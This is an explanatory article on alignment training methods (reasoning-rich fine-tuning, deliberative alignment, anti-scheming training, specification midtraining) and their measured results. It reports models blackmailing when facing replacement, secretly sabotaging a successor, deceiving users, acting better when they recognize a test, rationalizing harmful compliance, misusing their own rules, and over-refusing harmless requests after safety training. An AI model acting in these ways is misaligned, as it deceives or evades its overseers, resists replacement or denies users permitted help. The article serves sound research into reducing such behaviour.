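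Deleting the instructions from the training prompts teaches the model to produce the same kind of response from the scenario alone. If the instructions had stayed, the model could have learned to reason this way only when told to.

The number of examples does not explain the difference. When the researchers cut each dataset to exactly 8,000 transcripts and repeated some of the measurements, the results were similar. Increasing the training data from about 29 million tokens (word fragments that models process) to about 85 million lowered the rate further, to about 1%.

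### Advice to people with dilemmas

A low rate after training on near-copies of a test is hard to interpret, because the model may have learned only how to behave in that kind of story. Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a dataset of quite different conversations, in which the user faces the dilemma. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight. The assistant gives advice but never has to decide whether to do something unethical itself.

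In one example, a security architect for a power grid complains that staff must approve any defensive measure affecting more than 10% of the network's capacity. Attacks now move faster than the approvals, and the architect asks how far to raise the limit. Claude declines to name a number, explaining that the choice depends on details of the grid it doesn't know and that the people responsible for operations should be involved. It suggests allowing immediate automatic responses only when they are easy to reverse, and asks whether the approval process could be faster.

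| Data used to train Claude Sonnet 4 | Approximate size | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None added | none | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, ordinary good responses | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, more reasoning about values | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same kind of data, larger set | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

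Training on the advice data worked as well as training on the largest set of near-copy scenarios, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score for misaligned behavior on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misbehavior. It scored better than the models trained on either the small or the large set of near-copy scenarios.

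Anthropic's released models show the same risk from training on near-copies. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such scenarios, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on near-copies can make misalignment harder to detect without making it much less common.

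### Six steps to a training response

The researchers made the advice data with the following procedure:

1. They divided Anthropic's constitution into small sections that different prompts could address.
2. They generated scenarios in which a user wants help with a difficult problem, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.
3. Claude drafted a prompt for each scenario.
4. Claude reviewed the prompt and improved it, for example by removing background that a real user would be unlikely to give.
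5. Claude answered under a temporary system prompt that encouraged responses in line with the constitution.
6. Claude read the whole conversation beside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the response to fit it as closely as possible.

They used Claude Sonnet 4 to write the data because the larger Claude Opus 4 was more prone to agentic misalignment. To see which steps mattered, they left some out and trained new models. Without step 4, the misalignment rate was 2%, which is within the margin of error of the full procedure's rate. Without step 6, it was 19%, barely better than with no added training.

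The prompts therefore mattered much less than the final rewrite of the responses. This suggests that an author with a limited budget should spend most of their effort comparing each response with the written principle and revising it. Kutasov and colleagues think newer models could combine some of the steps.

### Whether the reasons caused the gain

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. The reasons here are the explanations in the visible response, because Claude's hidden reasoning was switched off for all the datasets in these comparisons. The experiments are consistent with their conclusion but don't isolate the effect of the reasons, because the better responses differed in other ways too.

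The ordinary responses also gave some reasons. In one published sample, an AI system that inspects ships has a chance to sabotage a competitor and refuses because sabotage would damage its integrity and could have unpredictable effects. The comparison is therefore between ordinary responses with some moral reasoning and improved responses with more.

The improved responses could also show better conduct. In a sample produced with the added instructions, the model declines to falsify performance data and plans to document the problem, object openly to an unfair measure and go through the proper channels. The filter checked only that the assistant had resisted the temptation. A model trained on these responses may have learned how to handle a legitimate complaint, which would help it in the test whether or not it had also learned the reasons for acting that way.

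The rewriting step raises the same difficulty. Responses from step 5 were already meant to follow the constitution, and they probably included reasons, as advice about a dilemma usually does. Rewriting could have improved the reasons, the recommendations, the tone or all three. The fall from 19% to about 1% shows that the quality of a response matters a lot, but it doesn't show which of these improvements caused the fall. A more direct test would keep each recommendation and change only the reason for it.

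### Changing the reasons on purpose

de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, ran smaller experiments that come closer to this test, using Qwen models instead of Claude. In the simplest one, they wanted a model to put every final answer in a box. They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems with boxed answers, then asked it about other subjects, such as gifts and technical problems. In another version, each training response began with a sentence announcing that the model always puts its final answer in a box. A third version began with an irrelevant sentence, "This is one question from a larger set of problems."

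| Training responses | Answers boxed outside mathematics |
|---|---|
| Examples only | 10.3% |
| Irrelevant sentence added | 62.5% |
| Reason added | 94.5% |
| Reason added, no training on the boxed answer | 97.4% |

The reason worked best, but the irrelevant sentence produced more than half of the gain. Other irrelevant sentences gave between 21.5% and 44.5%. De la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for this. The model may have learned to open every response with the same sentence, which then served as a cue for the box, but they did not test this. Whatever the cause, comparing responses with reasons to responses without them can overstate how much the content of the reasons contributed.

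The last row helps show how the reason works. Suppose a response to the question *x* consists of a reason *r*, a worked solution *s* and a boxed answer *y*. Ordinary fine-tuning minimizes the loss

−ln *P*(*r* | *x*) − ln *P*(*s* | *x*, *r*) − ln *P*(*y* | *x*, *r*, *s*).

In the last version, the researchers dropped the third term, so nothing in training directly rewarded boxing. The model still boxed nearly every answer, because it had learned to write the reason and then followed it. Inserting the sentence with the reason at the start of an untrained model's reply also made boxing more likely. Boxing still generalized well when that sentence appeared equally often in each of the first five positions, so the reason did not have to come first.

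Boxing is a poor stand-in for the restaurant principle in one respect, because a model should always box its answers but has to know when not to ask about missing facts. De la Fuente and Conmy tried conditional statements such as "box math only" on six larger open models, without training. All six boxed more answers in the categories they were told to box, but some still boxed mathematics when told not to. Models may therefore follow a statement about when to do something more reliably than one about when not to.

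Their second experiment changed the reasons but kept the recommendations. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on ordinary questions about food, pests and pets to make it take animal suffering seriously. GPT-4.1 wrote one set of responses and then rewrote them to make the concern for animals more explicit. A third set kept the practical recommendations of the rewritten responses but replaced the concern for animals with ordinary practical reasons.

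On 200 new prompts, models trained on either of the first two sets expressed more concern for animals than the model trained on practical reasons. They also answered coding questions normally, where animals were irrelevant. The difference in concern is better evidence that the content of a reason affects what a model learns, because the recommendations were meant to stay the same. But the score measured expressed concern, so a model that learned only to mention suffering would also score well. The experiment doesn't show how often the models' practical recommendations changed.

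In a third experiment, the researchers trained a model to argue against its own shutdown. The most explicit reasons again had the strongest effect, this time in 36 conversations with an automated auditor. Reasons can therefore spread unwanted traits as readily as wanted ones, and an author should check the reasons in a dataset as carefully as the actions.

### Rewarding good conduct directly

A model can also generalize broadly without written reasons to imitate. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained an OpenAI model on realistic conversations that called for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and caution about serious risks. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good response. In one, a user wants brighter lights on 620 warehouse robots before an important visit in 50 minutes, but the change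 would require installing new firmware while most of the robots are working. Under the criteria, a good response proposes the least risky workable plan and plainly states the remaining risk.

These conversations made up 5% of the training data. The researchers compared the resulting model with one that had the same amount of training on standard data alone. The new model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations outside the training set, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. It improved significantly, in the statistical sense, on 30 evaluations and declined significantly on three.

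In the most demanding test, the training data contained only conversations about health. The resulting model outperformed the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. For example, on coding tasks that it could pass only by cheating, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. As with Anthropic's advice data, training in one kind of situation improved behavior in another.

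A control experiment used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions. It produced no significant improvement on any of ten representative evaluations, while rewarding the beneficial traits improved seven. Difficult situations alone were not enough, which fits Anthropic's finding that good prompts achieved little without the final rewrite. In both cases, most of the improvement came from the standard the researchers applied to the responses.

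The new model also refused more often. Refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9% of responses on the alignment evaluations, and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. But refusals don't explain all of the improvement, because the new model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers looked only at cases where neither model refused.

The study is evidence that a model can generalize well without demonstrations that give reasons. It doesn't show that reasons are useless, because some of the criteria reward explaining risks or uncertainty, which may have taught the model to reason better. Jagadeesh and colleagues did not compare rewarding conduct alone with rewarding both conduct and reasons. Their method also differed from Anthropic's in the model, the training data and the use of reinforcement learning, so we can't compare the sizes of the two gains.

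### Better explanations without better decisions

Training a model to give good explanations can also improve the explanations more than the decisions. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, studied this in image classifiers, where researchers can control which evidence is available. The classifiers had to recognize an item of clothing on a photographic background. In the training images, a misleading cue, such as a colored patch in the corner, matched the right answer up to 95% of the time, but in the main test the cue was random.

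Here an explanation is a map of the parts of the image that most affect the model's answer. Explanation-guided learning adds a second term to the usual training loss,

*L* = *L*(prediction) + *λL*(explanation),

where *λ* sets the weight of the second term. One version penalized the model when its map highlighted anything outside the clothing. Another rewarded a close match between the map and the outline of the clothing. These methods raised the share of the map that fell on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy with random cues by at most 1.6 points.

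Another method used the outline to remove everything except the clothing from the training images, so the model could not use the patch. This raised average accuracy by up to 4.8 points, although it improved the maps less. To check what the models relied on, the researchers compared their accuracy on images containing only the clothing with that on images containing only the cue. Removing the background produced the most reliable shift toward the clothing when the cue was a patch or a strongly correlated background. It worked less well when the cue was a tint over the whole image, which the researchers could not remove without altering the clothing.

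These results seem to conflict with those of Lampinen and colleagues, whose explanations strongly affected which feature the agents used. The settings differ too much to identify the cause. Their agents predicted words, while the image classifiers had to produce maps of a certain shape. A visible explanation from a language model differs from both, because the model can act on words it has already written, as the boxing experiment showed.

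Dembinsky and colleagues nevertheless expect the same problem to become more important for language models, whose explanations can be persuasive without revealing what caused the answer. A model trained on explained bookings might still ask a question because the request is short, and then cite a missing fact as the reason.

### Reasons in the restaurant data

The training responses should contain only reasons that the author wants users to read, since the model will learn to write them. A short reason suits the question "For how many people?", but if a user asks how many days are in June, a reason for answering "30" would be clutter. If every training response includes a reason, the model may also start justifying simple answers. The scan for recurring patterns would detect this problem in the data.

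Advice offers a way around the problem, because good advice normally includes reasons. The author could write conversations in which a manager asks when a new receptionist should call customers back. The response would explain that a missing party size justifies a call, while a missing seating preference usually doesn't. No one has tested whether such conversations would teach a model when to ask its own users for information. Anthropic's result makes the idea worth trying, though that result concerned serious ethical choices.

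Training a model on responses written by a different model can make it less capable. De la Fuente and Conmy's small models correctly answered about 73% to 74% of the questions on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, before training. After training on rewrites by GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5, they answered 57% to 60% correctly. After training on their own rewrites, they answered 67% to 69% correctly, but showed the intended traits less strongly.

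Mixing some of the model's own answers to unrelated questions into the training data can reduce this loss of accuracy. In a larger experiment with Qwen3-32B, training on about 10,000 responses by Claude lowered GPQA accuracy from about 70% to 48%. Adding about 3,000 of Qwen's own answers from the start kept accuracy at 68.7%, and the rate of agentic misalignment was about 4%, compared with more than 40% before training. In a separate run, adding such answers only after the main training restored accuracy but erased most of the improvement in behavior.

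The author can test whether the reasons themselves help by training one copy of the model on responses that include the reason and another on responses that include an irrelevant sentence instead. This adapts the test proposed for explanations in a prompt. If both copies ask for missing facts equally well, the reasons' content contributed little. The score should ignore how convincing the explanations sound.

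## Training a model to reason from the written specification

A reason written into a training response explains one case, so the model still has to infer the general principle from thousands of such reasons. Deliberative alignment leaves less to infer because it teaches the model the principle itself and trains the model to apply it before answering.

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced the method for the company's o-series models, which reason at length before answering. In earlier safety training, developers used written rules only to label examples, and models received the labels but not the rules. OpenAI argues that models therefore needed a lot of data to infer the intended behavior and learned its boundaries poorly. These earlier models also had to answer immediately, without reasoning through borderline requests.

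### From the specification to the training data

The training has six steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. For each safety-related request, it puts the relevant part of the specification in the system prompt.
3. The model writes its reasoning, which refers to the specification, and then an answer.
4. A grader, which is another model with access to the specification, scores the results, and OpenAI discards the poor ones.
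5. OpenAI removes the specification from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the requests, reasoning and answers.
6. In reinforcement learning, the same grader rewards answers that follow the specification.

Step 5 makes the model learn the rules. Let *s* be the specification text, *x* the request, *r* the reasoning and *y* the answer. The model produces the data with probability *P*(*r*, *y* | *s*, *x*), but fine-tuning minimizes the loss

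−ln *P*(*r* | *x*) − ln *P*(*y* | *x*, *r*),

in which *s* no longer appears. To write reasoning that refers to the rules, the model now has to have their content in its weights. Kutasov and colleagues deleted their temporary instructions for a similar reason. Other researchers have adapted the procedure. Jin and colleagues used a short principle with cases in place of detailed rules, and Anthropic used a version of the fine-tuning stage as a baseline for training on documents.

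OpenAI's published sample of o1's reasoning shows the intended result. A user asked for a payment method for a pornography site that would keep the police from tracing them. The user had written the request in a simple letter-substitution code and told the model not to print the decoded text. o1 decoded the request, recalled that the policy forbids helping someone break the law, recognized the code as a trick, and refused. A model trained only on refusals of plainly worded requests would have had to recognize the scrambled letters as a similar case.

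In OpenAI's tests, o1 resisted attempts to get around its safeguards better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and it better balanced refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones. The training also carried over to unfamiliar safety situations. But o1 differed from the other models in much more than its safety training, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from learning the specification.

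### A request unlike any demonstration

Suppose a specification contains the restaurant principle: ask a question when the task depends on a fact that the user left out and that the model can't look up or safely assume. The training requests are about bookings, flowers and invitations. The model is then working as an agent on someone's computer, and the user writes, "The disk is full. Delete the old project folders and finish the build." No demonstration resembles this request, and the closest match might be the complete train-ticket order, which the model carried out without asking. Reasoning from the principle leads elsewhere:

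1. The task depends on which folders count as old, and the user didn't specify.
2. The model looks for the answer. It finds five folders, last changed between two months and three years ago, and no record of which projects are finished.
3. It can't safely assume an answer, because a wrong guess would destroy someone's work.
4. It asks which folders to delete.

If the computer had contained a list of finished projects, step 2 would have supplied the missing fact, and the model should have deleted those folders without asking.

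The model can still fail to recall the principle, apply it correctly, or act on its conclusion. If it recalled the principle 95% of the time, applied it correctly in 90% of those cases, and acted on its conclusion in 95% of the cases that remained, it would handle only about 81% of such requests by this route (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95). These rates are invented, but researchers have found failures at each step.

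### A short specification against covert actions

In 2025, OpenAI and the evaluation organization Apollo Research used deliberative alignment to reduce covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) gives an abridged version of the specification they used, with five rules and four general principles. The first rule forbids covert actions and strategic deception. Others require the model to report violations, to assume a doubtful action is a violation, and to refuse and alert someone if it can't comply. One principle is that no rationalization can override the rules.

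The researchers trained versions of o3 and o4-mini in a narrow set of situations where secretly breaking a rule would be advantageous. They then tested the models on 26 evaluations, with more than 180 environments, that different researchers had built independently. These covered other kinds of misconduct, such as sabotage and deliberate underperformance, so they tested generalization much more stringently than new examples of the behavior used in training would have. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

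The improvement was smaller on conversations that resembled ordinary use of ChatGPT. Deception, such as falsely claiming to have fixed a user's code, fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI measured it differently, so the two reductions aren't directly comparable, and the company does not fully understand why this one was smaller.

These figures compare the models before and after training, so they don't isolate the effect of the specification. The models also practiced resisting temptation, which might have helped without any written rules. Measuring the specification's effect requires training another copy of each model on the same situations, with the specification left out at every stage. A third copy, trained with a specification of similar length on an unrelated subject, could show whether the extra reasoning helps regardless of its content.

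The remaining failures were rare but serious. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes models that took covert actions without considering the specification, and others that reasoned about it and took covert actions anyway. In very rare cases, the models invented principles or badly misrepresented real ones.

Apollo Research and OpenAI also tested whether the training could override a bad goal. They trained o4-mini to secretly sabotage its successor, then gave it the anti-scheming training. This largely suppressed the sabotage, but a determined search still found cases in which the model pursued the hidden goal. The test would have been harder if they had also trained the model to resist correction.

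In a separate experiment, further training in skills such as coding raised o4-mini's rate of covert actions from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below the 8.7% measured before it was trained on the principles.

Before copying these rules, an author should consider how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Assuming the worst in doubtful cases makes sense for deception, where a false alarm does little harm. But in the restaurant specification, assuming that a doubtful fact is missing would bring back needless questions about window seats.

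### Recognizing the test

A model may behave better simply because it treats its situation as a possible test. With the anti-scheming training, the share of samples in which o3's reasoning mentioned a possible evaluation rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. For o4-mini, the share rose from 0.9% to 5.5%.

To find out whether this affected behavior, the researchers edited o3's reasoning. Covert actions became more common when they removed thoughts about evaluation and less common when they added them. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model recognizing tests, and that part would disappear in situations that don't look like tests. The smaller improvement on realistic conversations is consistent with this explanation but doesn't confirm it.

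The published rates roughly indicate how large this effect could be. In o3, explicit mentions of evaluation rose by 2.2 percentage points, while covert actions fell by 12.6 points. Even if each additional mention had prevented one covert action, that would explain only about a sixth of the drop. In o4-mini, mentions rose by 4.6 points and covert actions fell by 8.4, so the same assumption could explain more than half.

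This estimate leaves out cases where a model suspects it is being evaluated but doesn't say so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six open models it examined distinguished evaluation from ordinary use in the internal activity of at least some layers. Avoiding deliberative alignment wouldn't solve the problem, because the share of samples that mentioned evaluation rose from 2.0% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run that aimed only at capabilities.

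### When the specification changes

A model that has learned a specification by heart needs more training whenever the text changes. A developer can instead leave the specification in the prompt and guide how the model reasons about it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Boundaries*, present a method of this kind called ALIGN3, which needs no training. It has three stages, all within a single response:

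1. The model reasons about the request using the rules for a helpful, well-formed answer.
2. When it is about to stop reasoning, the procedure inserts the safety rules, and the model revises its plan to comply with them.
3. Before answering, the model checks the plan against all the rules and fills any gaps.

The researchers tested it on 1,500 requests in five settings, including children's stories and travel planning, with a total of 103 rules. About two thirds of the requests tempted the model to break a safety rule. A response that broke any safety rule scored 0. Any other response scored

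0.3 + 0.7*b*,

where *b* is the share of the relevant rules about helpfulness and form that it followed. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B, which had the rules in its prompt in every row.

| Method | Responses that broke no safety rule | Other rules followed | Overall score | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer without reasoning | 64.3% | 70.6% | 51.0 | 946 |
| Ordinary reasoning | 70.0% | 73.8% | 57.3 | 1,550 |
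| Longer reasoning | 70.1% | 73.5% | 57.3 | 1,837 |
| ALIGN3 | 76.4% | 74.8% | 62.9 | 1,832 |
| Repeated drafting and revision | 67.2% | 77.6% | 58.0 | 37,626 |

Longer reasoning used as many tokens as ALIGN3 but did no better than ordinary reasoning, so ALIGN3's advantage must come from returning to the rules in stages. But even with ALIGN3, nearly a quarter of the responses broke a safety rule in the prompt, so memorizing the rules can't be the only difficulty.

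The restaurant assistant could plan the booking, check whether a missing fact would make that plan wrong, and then compare its reply with the whole specification.

Developers who prefer training can automate much of the work of updating a model. In *SpecAlign*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) split OpenAI's specification into rules and built ten smaller specifications of 8 to 13 rules each. One model wrote requests designed to make another break a rule. Whenever a request succeeded, the model to be trained answered the same request with the rules in its prompt, and the researchers trained that model to prefer its own answer to the rule-breaking one. Training on only 277 to 720 such pairs per specification raised average compliance from 0.73 to 0.80 in Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.89 to 0.93 in Qwen3-8B, and from 0.83 to 0.92 in GPT-oss-20B. The method searches for the borderline cases that an author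 would find hardest to think of, but it does not train the model to reason about the rules.

### Old behavior after new training

OpenAI's models learned from their own reasoning, but developers of smaller models often train them on a stronger model's reasoning instead. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) examined the effects of this in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*. They had seven teacher models write reasoning based on safety policies, then removed the policies and fine-tuned six student models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on that reasoning.

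The training cut the success rate of PAIR attacks, which keep rewording a harmful request, from 68% to 18% on Qwen 2.5 7B, but only from 88% to 68% on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. A larger or safer teacher did not reliably produce a safer student. Weak teachers also damaged general ability. Training the 14-billion-parameter student on reasoning from a 1.5-billion-parameter model lowered its scores on mathematics and general knowledge by about half.

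The students' mistakes were inconsistent. When the researchers sampled eight responses to each harmful request, many of the requests that had produced an unsafe response the first time produced a safe one more than half the time. The unsafe responses also looked more like the work of the original model. To measure this, the researchers ran each response through the student both before and after training, took the internal representation *h* of the last token, and calculated the cosine similarity

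(*h*(after) · *h*(before)) / (‖*h*(after)‖ ‖*h*(before)‖).

Unsafe responses tended to have a higher similarity, as if the training had not affected them. Choosing the least similar of eight responses lowered attack success rates by a relative 28% to 35% on three benchmarks, while choosing one at random made almost no difference. The method still worked after reinforcement learning, so that stage had not removed the old behavior. However, the method also lowered scores by 7.6% in mathematics and 11.4% in general knowledge, and generating eight responses takes about eight times as much computation as generating one.

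After training, a restaurant model could still ask for the party size in most conversations and guess it in a few, as it did before. One good answer to a test request is therefore weak evidence that the model has stopped guessing, so the author should send each request several times.

### More refusals and longer answers

Safety reasoning can lead a model to treat harmless requests as suspect. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested STAR-1, a set of 1,000 training examples with policy-based reasoning, modeled on deliberative alignment. The harmful requests came from particularly difficult benchmarks.

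| Model | Complied with harmful requests, before | After | Refused harmless requests, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% | 41.0% | 6.0% | 45.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% | 39.2% | 21.2% | 49.8% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% | 35.8% | 38.5% | 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% | 71.7% | 44.9% | 14.8% |

The first three models became safer mainly by refusing more requests, both harmful and harmless. GPT-OSS-20B, which had complied with the fewest harmful requests before the training, changed in the opposite direction. None of the models improved on both kinds of request. OpenAI reported that o1 did, so it is possible, but o1 had far more training than 1,000 examples.

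Models trained this way can also miss a rule's relevance when they have to infer what the user wants. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested a model trained on STAR-1 with requests whose harmful aim was either stated outright or split into pieces across a long text. None of the model's responses were unsafe when the aim was stated outright, but 45% were unsafe when it was split up. The request to delete old folders is similar, since nothing in it states that a fact is missing.

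The reasoning also takes time and money, though it doesn't have to be long. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (Kim et al., 2026) trained models to restate the problem, judge in one sentence whether the request is harmful, and then either refuse or solve it. In one comparison, these models used an average of 69 tokens per query, while models trained on STAR-1 used two to four times as many. For the restaurant principle, one sentence on whether a needed fact is missing may also be enough.

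### Reasoning that excuses the answer or doesn't affect it

A model can identify the right rule and still break it. For example, In and colleagues instructed a small reasoning model to consider whether a request was harmful before responding. When asked for a sexist email about a coworker, the model reasoned that writing one would be unethical and illegal, then wrote it because the user had requested it. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) found that models trained to reason about mathematics or code sometimes invent innocent assumptions about the user to justify helping with a harmful request. A restaurant model could misuse the phrase "safely assume" in the same way, by deciding that a customer who asks for a table on Friday probably wants one for two.

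Sometimes a model reaches a conclusion in its reasoning but doesn't follow it in its answer. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong et al., 2025) tracked how strongly models' internal activity pointed toward refusal as they reasoned. In many poorly aligned models, this signal stayed strong throughout the reasoning, then dropped sharply just before the answer.

Ri and colleagues present evidence of a more basic problem, that the reasoning may contribute little to the decision. They trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity at the first token of the reasoning to predict whether the model would eventually refuse. Its balanced accuracy was 76% to 88%, compared with 50% for guessing. When they kept the first fifth of the reasoning and had the model continue from there several times, the outcome rarely changed.

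The models sometimes appeared to weigh both sides in their reasoning, switching between arguments for refusing and arguments for complying. Between 71% and 92% of these reversals had no significant effect on the answer. The rest nearly always moved the answer toward the new argument, so the models seldom used their reasoning even though they could.

An early decision can still be good, and training on a specification might improve it even if the model's later reasoning adds nothing. The study covers only whether open models of moderate size refuse or comply. In the covert-action tests, which used more complicated tasks, changing o3's reasoning did change its behavior. Still, the refusal study is a reason to give less weight to a model's account of why it followed a rule.

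In *On Deliberative Alignment*, Mowshowitz objects that knowing a rule's details is different from following it as its authors would want. He thinks the method helps a model that already shares its developers' aims avoid mistakes, but would only help a model with other aims pursue those aims more effectively. He also worries that a model that judges its own training data could reinforce any errors it started with. The anti-scheming specification rules out rationalizations in advance to address the first concern, but a model looking for an exception could misread that rule too.

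An author who can edit the model's reasoning can check whether that reasoning affects the reply. For the request "Book me a table for Friday", the author could change "The user left out the party size" to "The party size is two, according to the user's calendar" and let the model continue. If the reply still includes a question about the party size, something other than the stated reason is producing it.

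## Teaching the principles in documents before the demonstrations

Deliberative alignment teaches a model the rules and the behavior together, because the model learns the specification only from the reasoning in the training responses. A developer can instead teach the specification first, as general knowledge, and demonstrate the behavior afterward. By the time the model is trained on an ambiguous demonstration, it has already learned a principle that could explain the demonstration.

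Li and colleagues call their version of this method model spec midtraining. Midtraining comes after pretraining on a huge body of general text and before fine-tuning. The developer trains the model on synthetic documents that discuss the specification and the reasons behind it. As in pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word of each document. It then learns how to apply the specification by fine-tuning on demonstrations.

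### Writing the documents

For the restaurant principle, one document might be a forum post in which a receptionist praises an assistant for asking how many people were coming. Another might be a blogger's complaint about an assistant that also asked about window seats. Each would give or imply the reason, which is that a question is worth the user's time only when the task depends on the answer.

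Kutasov and colleagues describe how Anthropic generates its documents. Claude lists about a hundred types of document and splits them into several thousand subtypes, such as a French podcast known for its skepticism about AI progress. It drafts several documents for each subtype, and a new instance of Claude reviews and rewrites each draft. Anthropic instructs Claude to write critical and neutral documents as well as favorable ones, and not to invent facts about the constitution. Any words that a document attributes to Claude must fit the constitution, because the model could learn from a bad example even in a news story.

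The researchers also tested whether the format matters. They turned each document into a user's question and an answer with the same content, then trained separate models on the two versions. The models trained on documents learned the constitution's contents better and made up less about it. On open-ended questions about values, the difference was small. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that models get most of their knowledge from documents in pretraining and mostly learn from conversations how to use it. Conversations full of unfamiliar claims might instead teach the assistant to make things up.

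### Two lessons from the same cheese

The simplest test of model spec midtraining uses the cheese conversations, which are equally consistent with a preference for affordable things and a preference for American things.

Li and colleagues wrote two specifications with the same cheese preferences, one deriving them from affordability and the other from pro-American values. They trained two copies of the Llama 3.1-8B base model, each on documents about a different specification, and then gave both the same fine-tuning. Afterward, each model applied the value in its specification to subjects other than cheese.

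Models trained on the documents and general conversations showed the matching value less often than models trained on the documents and the cheese conversations.

The earlier Bayes' rule calculation suggests how the documents could have this effect. Incomplete bookings left the intended restaurant principle at its starting probability of 20%. If documents had first raised it to 80%, the same bookings would have left it there. The calculation doesn't explain why the cheese conversations strengthened the effect. Perhaps the documents teach the model facts about a particular assistant, and the demonstrations teach it to behave as that assistant.

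The experiment is only partly reproducible. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* repeats it on six models, as closely as the published materials allowed. Documents in praise of America could make a model more pro-American regardless of any cheese, so the researchers measured whether the documents changed what the cheese conversations taught. Let *T*₁₁ be how strongly a model shows the value after both the documents and the cheese conversations, *T*₁₀ after the documents only, *T*₀₁ after the conversations only, and *T*₀₀ after neither. The measure is

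*T*₁₁ − *T*₁₀ − *T*₀₁ + *T*₀₀,

which is zero if the two effects simply add up.

Of the 12 results (six models, two values each), six were clearly positive, one was barely positive, and five were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The pro-American documents had their largest effect on Llama (0.160) and the affordability documents had theirs on Mistral Nemo (0.199), but neither model was affected by the other set of documents. Documents can therefore determine how a model interprets ambiguous demonstrations, but an author can't assume they will in a particular model.

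### From conversations to agents

Li and colleagues also tried the method on agentic misalignment, using scenarios in which a model that handles a company's email learns that the company may replace it.

The specification for this experiment explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why a model with limited knowledge of its situation shouldn't rely on the idea that the end justifies the means. It also uses Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced. Each demonstration was a simple conversation of one exchange, very unlike the test, which was a long task with tools. The table shows the percentage of trials in which the model took a harmful action.

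| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 68 | 54 |
| Demonstrations with reasoning | 48 | 14 |
| Documents, then demonstrations with reasoning | 5 | 7 |

The second row follows the fine-tuning stage of deliberative alignment but omits its reinforcement learning, so it understates what the full method might achieve. The documents made a large difference to Qwen2.5 and a modest one to Qwen3. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* evaluated the published models again and measured a drop from 47.9% without the documents to 3.3% with them for Qwen2.5, and from 14.0% to 10.7% for Qwen3.

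Training on documents and then on demonstrations without reasoning also did better on both models than training only on demonstrations with reasoning. This could matter to developers who monitor a model's reasoning for signs of misconduct, since training directly on that reasoning might make it less revealing.

The documents also reduced the number of demonstrations needed. Li and colleagues kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the number of demonstrations. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about one fortieth as many demonstrations to reach comparable results. Qwen3 needed about one sixtieth as many without reasoning and one tenth with it. These savings don't include the cost of the documents, so they matter most to developers for whom good demonstrations cost much more than generated text.

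On Qwen3, the advantage disappeared at the largest amounts of data, where demonstrations with reasoning brought misalignment close to zero without any documents. A harder test might still show a difference between the two methods.

### Rules, reasons and more rules

The same method can show which kind of specification works best. Li and colleagues wrote three versions with the same five rules. One gave only the rules, one explained the values behind each rule, and one split each rule into many subrules to match the length of the version with explanations. They used equal amounts of training data for all three.

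Explanations and subrules both lowered misalignment. They differed more in how well they prevented policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own rules to justify a harmful action. The table shows how often this happened, in percent.

| Specification | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20 | 6 |
| Rules with subrules | 12 | 2 |
| Rules with reasons | 2 | 0 |

A reason can apply to cases that nobody listed, whereas a subrule covers one more kind of case. In the restaurant specification, a subrule might tell the model to ask for an address when a user orders flowers. The reason for asking is that a wrong guess could cause harm the user can't easily undo, which also applies to deleting old project folders.

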